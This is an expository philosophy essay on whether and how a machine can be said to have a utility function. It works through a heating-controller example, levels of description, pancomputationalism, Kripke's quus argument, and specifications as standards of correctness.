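# Specifying and referring to an agent's utility function across levels of description

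## What does it mean to say that a machine has a utility function?

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes an agent prefers. Economists and decision theorists use utility functions to describe how people and firms choose, and researchers in artificial intelligence also use them to state what they want a machine to achieve. The phrase "the machine's utility function" may not refer to one definite thing, though these researchers use it as if it did. A machine built to maximise a utility function is also a set of circuits, a body of machine code and a collection of subroutines, and people who describe it in these different ways can attribute different goals to it.

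A heating controller is enough to show the difficulty. Its job is to keep a room at 20°C, and its designer has written down this function:

U = −|room temperature − 20|

A room at exactly 20°C scores 0, and each degree above or below that lowers the score by one point. The controller can heat or idle. Its model predicts 21°C if it heats, which scores −1, and 17°C if it idles, which scores −3, so it heats.

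### Utility, expected utility and the representation theorem

Predictions are rarely that certain, and decision theorists handle the uncertainty by averaging. Briggs (2014), in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, defines the expected utility of an act as a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, where each weight is the probability that the act leads to that outcome:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o

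Suppose the heating valve sticks one time in five, and when it does, the room drops to 17°C. Heating now has an expected utility of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−3) = −1.4, which is still higher than the −3 for idling.

Here the choice was derived from the numbers, but one can also derive the numbers from an agent's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* gives the condition the numbers must meet. A lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. A utility function represents an agent's preferences if, for every pair of lotteries, the agent likes the first at least as much as the second exactly when the first's expected utility is at least as high.

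In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such a function exists for any agent whose preferences obey four axioms. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (transitivity). If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is as good as B (continuity). Mixing the same third lottery into two others, in the same proportion, never reverses the agent's preference between them (independence).

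The proof constructs the utility function from the agent's choices. If a controller ranks 20°C as the best available outcome and 17°C as the worst, these get the scores 1 and 0. To score 19°C, an experimenter offers the controller a choice between a certain 19°C and a gamble between 20°C and 17°C, and adjusts the odds until the controller prefers neither. A controller that follows U is indifferent when 20°C has a probability of 2/3, because the gamble's expected utility is then (2/3) × 0 + (1/3) × (−3) = −1, which is U's score for 19°C. So 19°C gets the score 2/3. The experimenter could fill in the rest of the scale in the same way without opening the casing.

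The function recovered this way runs from 0 to 1, whereas the designer's U runs from −3 to 0. Preferences fix a utility function only up to the choice of a zero point and a unit, so 2U + 100 represents this controller's preferences just as well as U does (heating scores 98 and idling 94, so it still heats). More importantly, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a suitable function exists as a mathematical object, which gives no reason to expect a copy of U, or of 2U + 100, anywhere inside the controller.

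In *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, an online discussion about AI safety, one participant objected that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem takes probabilities as given, whereas other results derive them from the agent's behaviour. Another replied that an observer could use a single source of agreed odds, such as well-tested coins, to measure the agent's other probabilities. The objector granted this, but pointed out that even the stronger theorems show only that an agent must act *as if* it first worked out probabilities and then picked the option with the highest expected value, and its internals need not be split into those two steps. The objector gave the example of the Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for estimating a changing quantity from noisy readings.

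This last point seems right, and it is the one that matters here. (There is also a cheaper sense in which any behaviour whatever fits some utility function, which makes bare existence worth even less.)

### Four ways to have one

The theorem doesn't put a utility function into the machine. People who say a machine "has" one mean at least four different things, and a good way to tell them apart is to ask what happens when somebody edits the function.

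In the simplest case, a machine's utility function is a distinct module in its code. For example, a program that controls a room's temperature might contain a routine that takes a temperature and returns −|temperature − 20|, which the planner calls on each temperature it predicts. A user who wants a warmer room can change the 20 to 22, and the planner will use the new target in every later choice.

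An engineer could also build a good controller without such a routine. One rule opens the valve when the room is cold, a timer starts the boiler earlier on frosty mornings, and a cut-off stops the boiler when the room gets too warm. Together these hold the room near 20°C, but no line of the program scores anything. The utility function is an aspect of how the whole controller operates. To change it, an engineer has to find every threshold involved, and missing one may result in a controller that is set to reach 22°C but shuts off the boiler at 21°C.

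The function may also be used only during training. A learning procedure adjusts a neural network over thousands of simulated winters, using U as the score, and the engineer then ships the network without the score. Changing U after that has no effect on anyone's room. The network itself may or may not pursue anything like U, since the learned goal can differ from the training objective.

A tenant who has never seen any code notices that the room returns to 20°C whenever a window has been opened, and describes the box as minimising the difference between the room's temperature and 20°C. This description may predict the box's behaviour very well. If the tenant changes the 20°C in the description to 22°C, the room's temperature stays the same and the description becomes less accurate.

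In a simple, well-made controller, the routine, the designer's formula and the tenant's description all agree, which is presumably why people switch between these senses of "utility function" without noticing. Switching causes some problems, though. An engineer who proposes to repair a machine by correcting its utility function assumes that the function is a module inside the machine. In the other three senses, the machine has no such part to correct.

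### The designer's problem

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), place the utility function outside the machine. Their function U assigns a number to each possible history of the environment and defines the problem the designer has to solve. They add that some designs may include an explicit copy of U, but that this is "by no means required".

Their definitions keep three things apart. An agent function f is an abstract mapping from everything the agent has perceived so far to an action. A program l is a piece of code. An architecture M is the machine that runs the code. A program running on an architecture implements some agent function, Agent(l, M), and the designer values the program by the history that results when it acts in an environment E:

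V(l, M, E) = U(effects(Agent(l, M), E))

If the designer isn't sure which environment the machine will face, V becomes an average over the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. V is then an expected utility that the designer computes to evaluate a program, though the program itself need not compute expected utilities. The best program, called bounded-optimal, is the one with the highest V among all those that M can run.

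Russell and Subramanian's worked case is an automated mail sorter, which reads the address on each letter and must send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives, or the machine jams. The designer has a stock of decision procedures, each with a running time and an expected quality. Russell and Subramanian prove that when the deadline is known, the best program is the single highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. An example in the same paper has three procedures, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and running times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds. Given a six-second deadline, the designer would install the one rated 0.5. The finished sorter reads addresses, but it need contain no information about accuracy rates or how bad a jam would be, because the designer has already done all the maximising.

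This account explains how a machine can serve a utility function that it does not contain. However, it makes "the controller's utility function" mean the function of whoever set the problem. A tenant who wants comfort and a landlord who wants to protect a piano might buy the same controller, running the same program, and it would then have two utility functions, or none of its own. If the phrase is to refer to a fact about the controller itself, we have to examine the controller, which raises the question of how to describe it.

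### Levels of description

A level of description is a choice of variables and laws used to describe a system. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980) sets out the standard levels that computer engineers use and proposes a new one above them. The left and middle columns below follow Newell, and the right column applies his levels to the heating controller at the moment it decides.

| Level | What the system processes | The controller's decision |
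|---|---|---|
| Device | Electrons, magnetic domains | Charge moves through a semiconductor |
| Circuit | Voltage and current | The voltage rises on the wire to the valve |
| Logic | Bits | A comparison of two bit patterns yields a 1 |
| Program (or symbol) | Symbolic expressions | The score for "heat" exceeds the score for "idle", so the program calls the valve routine |
| Knowledge | Knowledge | The agent has the goal of 20°C and the information that heating gets closer to it, so it heats |

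Each row covers the whole decision. Newell held that engineers can define every level on its own terms (a programmer needn't know any electronics) and can also reduce it to the level below, and that the two definitions have to agree. He also insisted that the levels are more than points of view, because most arbitrary circuits have no description in terms of bits, and engineers have to build the special ones that do. The levels are approximations, because errors at a lower level can produce behaviour that nobody can explain at the level above.

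Goals appear only in the top row, where the system is an agent with a body, some knowledge and some goals. The agent follows one law, the principle of rationality, under which it selects an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals. At the lower levels, one can point to the memory cells that hold a symbolic expression, but in Newell's theory no physical structure is the agent's knowledge. An observer ascribes the knowledge and the goals, and the ascription is correct if the agent behaves as if it had them.

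In Newell's account, computer levels describe the machine but not its surroundings. He remarked that there is no description of an aeroplane in the terms that describe the registers of its onboard computer. Similarly, U is about *room temperature*, but the controller's circuits contain only a voltage from a sensor, or a bit pattern that stands for a reading. Newell also didn't think goals and knowledge always settle what an agent will do. His example was a short story that ends without revealing whether a princess sent her lover to the door hiding a tiger or the one hiding her rival. A complete utility function would settle her choice, but only by positing a ranking of everything in advance, and in Newell's view that "abandons the enterprise" of explaining actions by goals and knowledge. The heating controller avoids this problem because it has one goal and a score for every temperature,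 but more complicated machines may not.

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes a similar hierarchy of three strategies that people use to predict what a system will do. People who take the physical stance make predictions from the system's physical makeup and the laws of physics. Those who take the design stance assume that the system will behave as its makers designed it to, which is how anybody can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on springs or batteries. Those who take the intentional stance treat the system as a rational agent, work out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predict that it will act on them. They might say, for example, that a thermostat switches off the boiler because it "believes" the room has reached the right temperature.

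This way of attributing goals may be too permissive. Dennett himself points out that one could describe the lectern in his lecture room as wanting above all to stay where it is, and correctly predict that it will stay there. He answers that this description yields no prediction we didn't already have. The observer chooses whether to adopt the stance, but how well it then works is an objective matter. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* offers a somewhat stricter condition. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different cues, and the goal of getting food covers all these cases, while no single chemical explanation covers just them. By that standard, a controller with one sensor and one switch barely qualifies as having a goal, since a single mechanism explains everything it does.

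Dennett also noticed that little of a thermostat's supposed goal is specific to heat. The same mechanism, connected to different inputs and outputs, will regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. On this reading, the heating controller contains −|x − 20| for some x, and the sensor and boiler make x the temperature of a room. He thought that richer connections would narrow down what the mechanism could be regulating. If it is given an eye that recognises shivering people, some information about geography and the ability to buy fuel, it eventually becomes hard to imagine any other job it could do.

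### The machine in the room

So far we have treated the controller as separate from the room it heats. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call an agent "dualistic" if it is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through fixed channels. Their main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which no physical computer could run. Russell and Subramanian's framework is also partly dualistic. It keeps the agent's internal states in a separate set from the environment's states, and it treats the agent's architecture as a fixed interpreter, so nothing that happens in the environment can damage the program.

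Real machines have no such protection. An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it acts on, made of parts that can change or fail. Demski and Garrabrant list four features of such an agent: it has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and it is made of the same kind of stuff as everything around it. The heating controller already has some of these features. It sits on the wall of the room it heats, the heat it turns on warms its own chips, and the memory cell that holds the number 20 is a physical object, just like the radiator. It can't reason about itself, but a more capable controller with access to its own code could.

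A dualistic agent's utility function can remain a piece of mathematics, but any copy stored inside an embedded agent is an object that heat might corrupt or the agent itself might overwrite. Suppose the designer therefore wants to add the instruction "take no action that would change the controller's utility function." Here "the controller's utility function" could mean the formula on the specification sheet, the compiled routine, the memory cell that holds the 20, the score from a training run, or the pattern the tenant sees in the box's behaviour. The instruction doesn't specify which of these it means, and as long as everything works, all of them can assign −1 to heating and −3 to idling.

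## Why does one machine seem to want different things at different levels?

An electronics engineer, a programmer and a homeowner will describe the same heating controller with different variables, and each can only write a utility function over the variables they use. Their functions may rank outcomes the same way on an ordinary evening but differently on an unusual one.

### The controller at four levels

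The engineer's variables are the voltages at each point in the circuit. Suppose the temperature sensor outputs a tenth of a volt per degree, so that 20°C corresponds to 2.0 volts. The engineer could describe the circuit as maximising −10 × |sensor voltage − 2.0|, which gives the same scores as the designer's U as long as the sensor is at the same temperature as the room. With a circuit diagram, the engineer can predict when the voltage on the valve wire will rise and what will happen if a wire comes loose.

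At the level of machine instructions, the variables are the numbers in the chip's memory cells and registers (small stores for the data the chip is working on). One possible utility function over these variables gives a point for each step in which the chip carries out its next instruction correctly. The controller maximises this function almost perfectly, but so would the same chip in a washing machine. Somebody with a full listing of the instructions could use it to predict every number in every register, and knowing the function would add very little to that prediction.

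The programmer describes the controller using plans, predicted temperatures and scores, and the utility function is −|predicted temperature − 20|. The programmer can predict the controller's choice from the scores of its two plans, without knowing what kind of chip it has.

Described as a product, the controller serves its owner, and its utility function could be the owner's comfort minus the cost of fuel. If the owner goes away for two weeks in January, this function is higher if the empty house cools to 8°C. The controller will hold it at 20°C anyway, because it can't detect that everybody has left. So this function is a better guide to what people will do than to what the controller will do. The owner will probably turn the dial down before the next trip, and the manufacturer may put a motion detector in the next model.

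Suppose a child leaves a candle under the sensor. The room cools to 12°C while the sensor stays at 20°C. The engineer's function gives this situation the top score of 0, whereas the designer's formula, which is about the room, gives it −8. The controller idles, as we would expect from the engineer's function, and none of its parts has failed. The two functions have different domains, meaning that they assign numbers to different sets of things. Naming a level doesn't always determine the domain. Two programmers who agree that the function scores a "predicted temperature" might still disagree about whether this means the temperature of the room or the next reading from the sensor.

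### A utility function for anything

It is also too easy to find a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) uses the term O-maximizers for agents that choose actions to maximise the expected utility of their whole history of actions and observations. He points out that every agent can be written as an O-maximizer, so O-maximizers have no characteristic behaviour.

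His proof is short. Take any agent, and let A be the rule that gives its next action from everything that has happened so far. Then define:

U_A(history) = 1 if every action in the history is the one that A gives, and 0 otherwise

An agent that maximises U_A must follow A at every step, because a single departure permanently reduces the score to 0. The same construction works for any A, so even a broken controller that opens its valve only on Tuesdays maximises a function that scores 1 for doing so.

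Dewey's result is compatible with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which only covers agents with orderly preferences, because the two results concern utility functions with different domains. Consider an agent that takes an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry, and a cherry over an apple. A function that assigns numbers to fruits can't explain these choices, because the apple would have to score higher than the banana, the banana higher than the cherry, and the cherry higher than the apple. (Equal scores would permit these choices, but they would permit any others too.) Dewey's function scores histories instead. It can give a 1 to "took the cherry when offered a cherry or an apple" and a 0 to "took the apple when offered a cherry or an apple", so it never has to rank the fruits themselves. We therefore learn almost nothing from the claim that an agent "has a utility function"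 unless we know the function's domain.

The Unix program "cat" copies its input to its output. By Dewey's construction, it maximises a function that scores 1 if the output is what cat's source code would produce and 0 otherwise. To write this function down, we must already know what cat does with every possible input, so the function doesn't help us predict what cat will do. A faulty version of cat that dropped every third line would maximise the function built from its own code just as well. The function also gives us no reason to expect cat to acquire more memory or stop somebody from switching it off. People who worry about such behaviour usually have in mind functions that score states of the world, whereas this one scores text inside a computer.

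One could build an O-maximizer this way. It would run A to find A's action, give that action a score of 1, and then perform it because it had the highest score. It would technically be a utility maximizer, though the scoring would not affect what it did.

### The rock on the windowsill

Philosophers of computation have a similar problem with programs. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite-state automaton, which is a list of states with a rule for which state follows which. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) reconstructs the argument before replying to it. Suppose an automaton switches between A (heating) and B (idling) every minute, as a controller might on a mild day, and a rock sits on the windowsill from 12:00 to 12:07.

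Putnam assumed that a rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because it is always exposed to changing radiation from outside. We can therefore label its states over the seven minutes s1 to s7. Let *a* mean "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and *b* mean "s2 or s4 or s6". The rock then passes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*. If we pair *a* with heating and *b* with idling, the rock has gone through seven minutes of the controller's program. We could do the same for any other sequence of states, so the rock would implement every automaton of this type.

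Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, made a similar claim about the wall behind him. Some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same structure as the word processor WordStar, so on the standard definition of computation the wall is running WordStar. He traced the problem to how we define computers. We define carburettors and thermostats by their physical effects, so they can't be made from just any material, but we define computers by the assignment of 0s and 1s, which we can assign to anything. If Searle is right, the heating controller keeps the room near 20°C as a plain physical fact, but one of its memory cells holds the number 20 only relative to some interpreter.

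Chalmers replied that a system implements a program only if the connections between its states are reliable, so that *whenever* it is in a state paired with A, it goes into one paired with B. Putnam's rock fails this condition because he fitted the pairing to one particular seven minutes. If a cloud had passed over at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state that Putnam hadn't paired with anything. The rock also has no states paired with the parts of the program that didn't run. A controller's program includes a rule for when somebody opens a window, even on days when the windows stay shut. In Chalmers's terms, Putnam matched the rock only to a *trace* of the automaton, which is the sequence of states from a single run.

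Chalmers then showed that this reply isn't enough by itself. Suppose an object contains a clock (a part that goes through a fixed sequence of states whatever happens around it) and a dial (a part that stays wherever it is set). We can pair the clock's states with the run that occurred, and use the other dial settings for the runs that didn't. The object then meets the stricter condition for every automaton that takes no input. Most objects probably contain something that can serve as a clock, and marks on a rock can serve as a dial.

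He concluded that automata without inputs are too simple to be interesting. When a program takes inputs, each of its states must lead to different successors depending on the input, but a clock advances the same way whatever the input. But he also found that a system with the right outputs for every input implements every automaton with that pattern of inputs and outputs, provided it also contains a dial and a record of all its past inputs. His example is a machine that always outputs 0. If we add a dial and a record, it also implements a machine that checks whether each number is prime and then outputs 0 regardless.

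This loophole matters for the heating controller. Two controllers could behave identically even though one has a planner that scores predicted temperatures and the other has fixed thresholds. If we added a dial and a record of past readings to the threshold controller, it would count as running the planner's program. The question of which one contains a utility function would then have no answer.

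To avoid this, Chalmers proposed describing a system as a combinatorial state automaton, in which the state is a list of components, each in its own physical region, with rules for how each component depends on the others. Under this definition, a chip runs the planner only if separate parts of it hold the target and the predictions for heating and idling, and changing any one of these alone would have the effect the program specifies. The threshold controller has no such parts. Cheating is still possible in principle, but every component would need to record the previous state of all the others. A cheating system with three components would triple in size at each step, so after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10^47 times its original size.

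Chalmers admitted that his definition needs more work. He wanted to exclude these enormous systems as well, but wasn't sure how. The requirement of separate regions may also be too strict, because ordinary computers with virtual memory move data around.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replied by defending a weaker claim than Putnam's: over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program. This reply has some force in the debate about consciousness, since it is odd to think that what somebody feels now could depend on parts of the brain that are doing nothing. (Chalmers credits Tim Maudlin with a worry of this kind.) It seems much less forceful for utility functions. Someone who asks what a controller's utility function is usually wants to know what the controller will do on a night colder than any it has operated in, and a trace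 of past nights doesn't show that.

### Changing one thing at a time

In a counterfactual test, we ask what a system would do if some part of it or its surroundings were different. The table below applies several such tests to the controller at the moment it predicts 21°C if it heats and 17°C if it idles, and therefore heats.

| Change | Effect on the machine code | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|
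| Engineers fit a chip with a different instruction set and recompile the program | Nearly every instruction is different | Still heats (−1 against −3) |
| The owner lowers the target to 18°C | One stored number is different | Idles (−3 against −1) |
| The owner raises the target to 22°C | One stored number is different | Still heats (−1 against −5) |
| The model predicts 26°C for heating | One stored number is different | Idles (−6 against −3) |
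| The owner leaves for two weeks | None | Still heats (−1 against −3) |

The amount of code that changes is a bad guide to whether the utility function has changed. A new chip replaces almost the whole machine-code description without affecting the choice of plan, while a new target changes a single number and can reverse that choice. A single test can also mislead. With these two predictions, the controller will heat for any target above 19°C, so somebody who raised the target to 22°C and watched only this decision might conclude that the target had no effect.

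These tests also show a fault in Dewey's function, slightly different from the one in Putnam's rock. Dewey's rule A covers every possible history, so U_A gives the right answer even for cases that haven't arisen, but it fails when we change the machine. If the owner lowers the target to 18°C, the controller follows a new rule, and we must work out that whole rule before we can write the new U_A. With −|predicted temperature − 20|, we replace the 20 with 18 and can immediately predict the new behaviour.

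The goal we ascribe to a machine often fails to predict what it does when its circumstances change. The essay *Reducing Agents* describes a robot that sweeps its surroundings with a camera and fires a laser at anything that looks blue enough. If we put a colour-inverting lens over the camera, the robot will shoot at yellow things without trying to remove the lens or correct for it, so a goal of minimising the amount of blue in the world doesn't predict its behaviour. Another robot wins 37 games of Connect 4 in a row, and its code contains a search for the move with the best guaranteed result. But if someone briefly covers the top of the board as it releases a piece, the robot carries on as though it had made its move. The essay concludes that neither robot has the goal we would naturally ascribe to it, and that each robot's source code predicts what it will do in every context.

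This goes a bit too far, because although the Connect 4 robot doesn't maximise its wins on the plastic board, it may well maximise its wins on the board represented in its memory. That description still holds in the test with the covered board. The mistake was about the domain of the utility function. Source code also has limits. We can't work out from the blue robot's code that it will shoot at yellow things unless we know about the lens, and the code is unreliable as a guide when the hardware is faulty.

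### One act under several descriptions

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe shows how a single event can be purposeful under one description and not under another. She imagines a man moving his arm up and down on the handle of a pump. He is pumping water, refilling a house's supply, and poisoning the people who live there. He is also contracting certain muscles and may be tapping out a rhythm. All of these descriptions can be true of the same movements, though he need not intend the rhythm or know anything about the muscles.

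He is performing a single act that fits every one of these descriptions. *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching page from the University of Notre Dame's God and the Good Life, gives Anscombe's simpler example of a man who knows he is sawing a plank but doesn't know that it belongs to Smith. His sawing the plank and his sawing Smith's plank are the same act. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* makes the same point with Oedipus, who struck a man intentionally and struck his father unintentionally with one blow.

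Asking "why?" puts some of the descriptions in order. The man moves his arm to pump water, and he pumps water to refill the supply. The philosopher Elijah Millgram compares the descriptions to nested dolls, since each one takes in more of the surroundings than the last. Anscombe also offers a test of purpose, which is that somebody who accepts that Q won't happen if he does P can't be doing P in order to bring about Q. For example, if the man learns that the pipe to the house is disconnected but keeps pumping as before, he is no longer pumping in order to poison anyone.

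We can run a version of this check on the heating controller, although it can't answer questions or accept anything. When its model predicts that heating will take the room to 26°C, it stops choosing to heat, which supports the description "it heats to bring the room closer to 20°C". Its choice stays the same when the price of fuel triples, so "it heats to save its owner money" fails. The controller also warms its own chips and makes the valve click every time it heats, but neither effect influences its choice.

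The controller makes one decision, and the four descriptions of it in terms of voltages, instructions, plans and service to an owner can all be true. This doesn't mean the controller contains four agents with different desires, though only some of the descriptions mention what the decision depends on.

### Is one level the right one?

One might conclude from this that the program level is privileged and that the controller's real utility function is the one its planner uses. A good reason is that this function explains the effects of changing the target or the model's predictions, even after engineers replace the chip. It would be strange to treat the chip's tendency to execute instructions as a competing goal, since the chip would execute them whatever the program was for.

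This rule works for this controller because it has a planner, but a controller made of thresholds doesn't compare scores at any level. The rule also gives the wrong advice for some jobs. An electrician who wants to know why the valve is stuck needs the voltages, and a landlord deciding whether to buy fifty controllers should care more about comfort and fuel than about the planner.

Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, argues that describing something as an agent is a modelling choice, which we should judge by how well it predicts in a given context. His main example is a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest path through a maze to food. Control theorists model it as a network of tubes, where the density ρ of living material in tube i changes according to:

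dρᵢ/dt = α(ρᵢ* − ρᵢ) + β Σ (ρⱼ − ρᵢ), summed over the neighbouring tubes j

Here ρᵢ* is the density that the tube tends towards, and α and β set the strength of this tendency and of the flow between tubes. The model needs no other goal-directedness. Developmental biologists describe parts of the mould as small agents with local goals, computer scientists describe the whole as an optimisation algorithm, and cognitive scientists would likely deny that it is an agent at all. Hallgren holds that none of these descriptions is simply wrong, because each makes good predictions in some settings.

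His examples also suggest a limit to this tolerance. On his account, the cognitive scientists' framework predicts that the mould won't carry anything over from one maze to the next, and the biologists' framework predicts that it will adapt to new kinds of disturbance. Experimenters can check both predictions. The describer's purpose determines which questions to ask about the mould, but doesn't affect how it behaves.

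Philosophers of computation have had much the same argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* reports a proposal by Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini (2024) for separating real computation from spurious pairings of physical states with symbols. They require each physical state to be exactly as informative about the course of the computation as the symbol paired with it. Suppose we pair a warming rock's temperatures with the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1. We can tell from the rock's exact temperature whether it is at the first 0 or the second, but not from the symbol 0 alone, so the rock isn't computing under this pairing. The reply *Who's afraid of unlimited pancomputationalism?* compares computation to counting. The number of things on a table depends on whether we count decks or cards, and we don't need a rule for which counts are legitimate. The paper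 argues that we should likewise ask which computational descriptions best serve our scientific ends.

Chalmers's view lies between these and seems the most convincing. He agrees that nearly every system implements more than one automaton and that our purposes may determine which one we talk about, but he holds that whether a system implements a *given* automaton is an objective matter. Searle would not accept this. He thought a tighter definition could probably stop his wall from running WordStar, but that treating anything physical as a symbol would still require an observer. Even so, once an observer has decided which voltages count as the number 20, whether the controller will idle when that number becomes 18 no longer depends on the observer.

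If this is right, people who refer to a machine's utility function have to specify the level of description, the function's domain, and how the machine would choose in cases that haven't arisen, including cases in which somebody has altered one of its parts. For the heating controller, a designer might write, "At the level of the program that compares plans, the function is −|x − 20|, where x is the model's prediction of the next sensor reading. For every x that the model can produce, and on any chip that runs this program, the controller picks the plan with the highest score."

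This definition makes the instruction "take no action that would change the controller's utility function" much clearer. The instruction allows engineers to fit a new chip and recompile the program, but forbids the controller to replace the 20 with an 18. It doesn't forbid anyone to put a candle under the sensor, because the candle changes the readings but not the function. To rule out the candle too, a designer has to define x as the temperature of the room, and the current program does not maximise the resulting function.

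## Which function does a machine compute when its hardware departs from its program?

So far the heating controller's chip has always carried out its program correctly, but real chips sometimes don't. Suppose the controller has again predicted 21°C for heating and 17°C for idling, and has stored the two scores, −1 and −3, as eight-bit numbers in two's complement, the format nearly all chips use for whole numbers. The leftmost bit is worth −128 and the others are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the score for idling is stored as 11111101, or −128 + 64 + 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 1 = −3.

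Just before the program compares the scores, a stray particle flips the leftmost bit of the idling score. The memory cell now contains 01111101, which is 125. Since 125 is higher than −1, the controller idles and the room cools to 17°C.

The program is the same as before, and the chip compared the two numbers correctly. We could say that the controller still has the utility function −|x − 20| and computed one of its values incorrectly. We could also say that it briefly had a different utility function, under which idling was the best action.

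### A fault that lasts

The second description sounds like a joke when the fault lasts for a microsecond, but it is harder to dismiss when the fault is permanent. Suppose the leftmost bit of every score the program calculates is stuck at 0. Each negative score then rises by 128, and a score of 0 stays where it is. The controller now works with this function:

U′(x) = 128 − |x − 20| if x is any temperature other than 20, and U′(20) = 0

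| Predicted temperature | Score under U | Score under U′ |
|---|---|---|
| 17°C | −3 | 125 |
| 19°C | −1 | 127 |
| 20°C | 0 | 0 |
| 21°C | −1 | 127 |

This controller will choose a plan that leads to 19°C or 21°C over any other, and will choose almost any plan over one that leads to 20°C. If heating leads to 21°C and idling to 17°C, it heats, just as it did before the fault, so its owner may not notice the fault for weeks. But if heating would bring the room to exactly 20°C, it idles.

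We can work all this out from U′. If the owner changes the target to 18°C, we can predict the new behaviour by replacing the 20s in U′ with 18s, so U′ passes the counterfactual tests that Dewey's all-purpose function failed. No function of temperature alone can predict the momentary flip. The controller scores 17°C at −3 a minute before the flip and again a minute after it, so to get the 125 we would have to add the time and the state of one memory cell to the function's inputs.

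So there is a fairly good case that the controller with the stuck bit maximises U′. Its owner would still correctly say that it is broken, but explaining what makes it broken is surprisingly hard.

### Plus, quus and malfunction

The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that nothing in the physics of a machine determines which function it computes. His best-known example is "quus", an invented operation that gives the same answers as addition for small numbers and 5 for larger ones. *Kripke contra computationalism* (Feser 2012) applies the example to computers. A machine that has only ever added numbers below a million has a record that fits both addition and a version of quus that departs from addition at a million. If the machine is then given larger numbers and outputs 5, we can call this a mistake in addition or a correct answer for quus. A longer record wouldn't settle which function it computes,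 because we could always choose a version of quus with a higher threshold.

Kripke developed the argument about machines in a 1984 lecture. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reconstructs the lecture from a transcript. His target was functionalism, the view that mental states are something like the steps of a program that the brain runs. A functionalist has to explain what makes one part of that program multiplication, and can't simply say that it gives the product of any two numbers, because no machine with limited storage can do this.

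The heating controller has the same limitation even when nothing is wrong with it, so strictly speaking it never computed −|x − 20| for every x. Eight bits can hold only the integers from −128 to 127. If the model predicted 160°C, the correct score would be −140, but a program that kept only the last eight bits would store 116. The controller would then choose 160°C over 20°C.

Treating the program as an abstract object with unlimited storage, and the chip as an imperfect copy of it, doesn't settle which function the machine computes. Every physical copy sometimes malfunctions and eventually breaks down, so its outputs fit other abstract programs just as well. Burgess's example is "nultiplication", which gives the product of two numbers if both are below some N and 0 otherwise, where N is greater than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. Nobody will ever give a machine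 a problem on which multiplication and nultiplication have different answers.

Kripke argues that we can't identify the function by asking what the machine *would* output if it didn't malfunction. An object malfunctions if it isn't doing what it is supposed to do, and physics doesn't determine what objects are supposed to do. Burgess calls this the most crucial point in the lecture. It may be a physical fact that the controller is malfunctioning *considered as an implementation of U*. But let U* be the function that agrees with U except that it gives idling a score of 125 at 6:03 this evening. Considered as an implementation of U*, the controller worked perfectly at 6:03, and it would have malfunctioned if the particle had missed.

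U* is a silly function, and one might rule it out because U is so much simpler. Kripke considered this reply and objected that nobody had worked out the right measure of simplicity, and that any human measure would itself need interpreting. Burgess raises a version that he thinks Kripke didn't answer, based on the work of David Lewis. Perhaps some distinctions exist in nature whether or not anybody draws them, like the planes along which a crystal splits, and our imperfect attempts at multiplication pick out the nearest one. (Burgess himself responds to this idea with an "incredulous stare".)

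I think simplicity has a more practical problem, which the stuck bit brings out.

After the fault, the simplest function that fits the controller's scores is U′. Someone who judged by simplicity alone would conclude that the controller is working properly and that its owner is mistaken about its purpose.

Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replied that the usual account of physical computation can escape Kripke's criticism without circular reasoning. The dispute is most pressing for brains, which nobody designed. Kripke's explanation was that we overlook the problem in computers because somebody built them to run a particular program. That suggests judging the heating controller's errors against what its designer wrote down.

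### The specification as the standard

Many philosophers of computer science take this approach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* quotes Raymond Turner's definition: "something is a specification when it is given correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". Turner contrasts specifications with models. A meteorologist changes a model that doesn't match the storm, whereas an engineer changes a controller that doesn't match its specification. The formula −|x − 20| could be either a model or a specification. A tenant who uses it to describe the box on the wall should replace it with U′ once the bit sticks, but a designer who uses it as a specification should replace the chip.

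The main alternative is the causal theory, on which an artefact's function is whatever its physical capacities allow it to do. In the entry's example, a phone app blocks calls from call centres. If it starts to block the owner's friends as well, the causal theory implies that the app has acquired a new function rather than developed a fault. The theory also can't separate what the phone is for from its side effects, such as getting warm during a long call. Letting the designer's or user's intentions fix the function solves both problems, but leaves it unclear how an intention attaches to a piece of silicon. Turner suggests combining the two theories, since a function needs both a working device and somebody who wants it.

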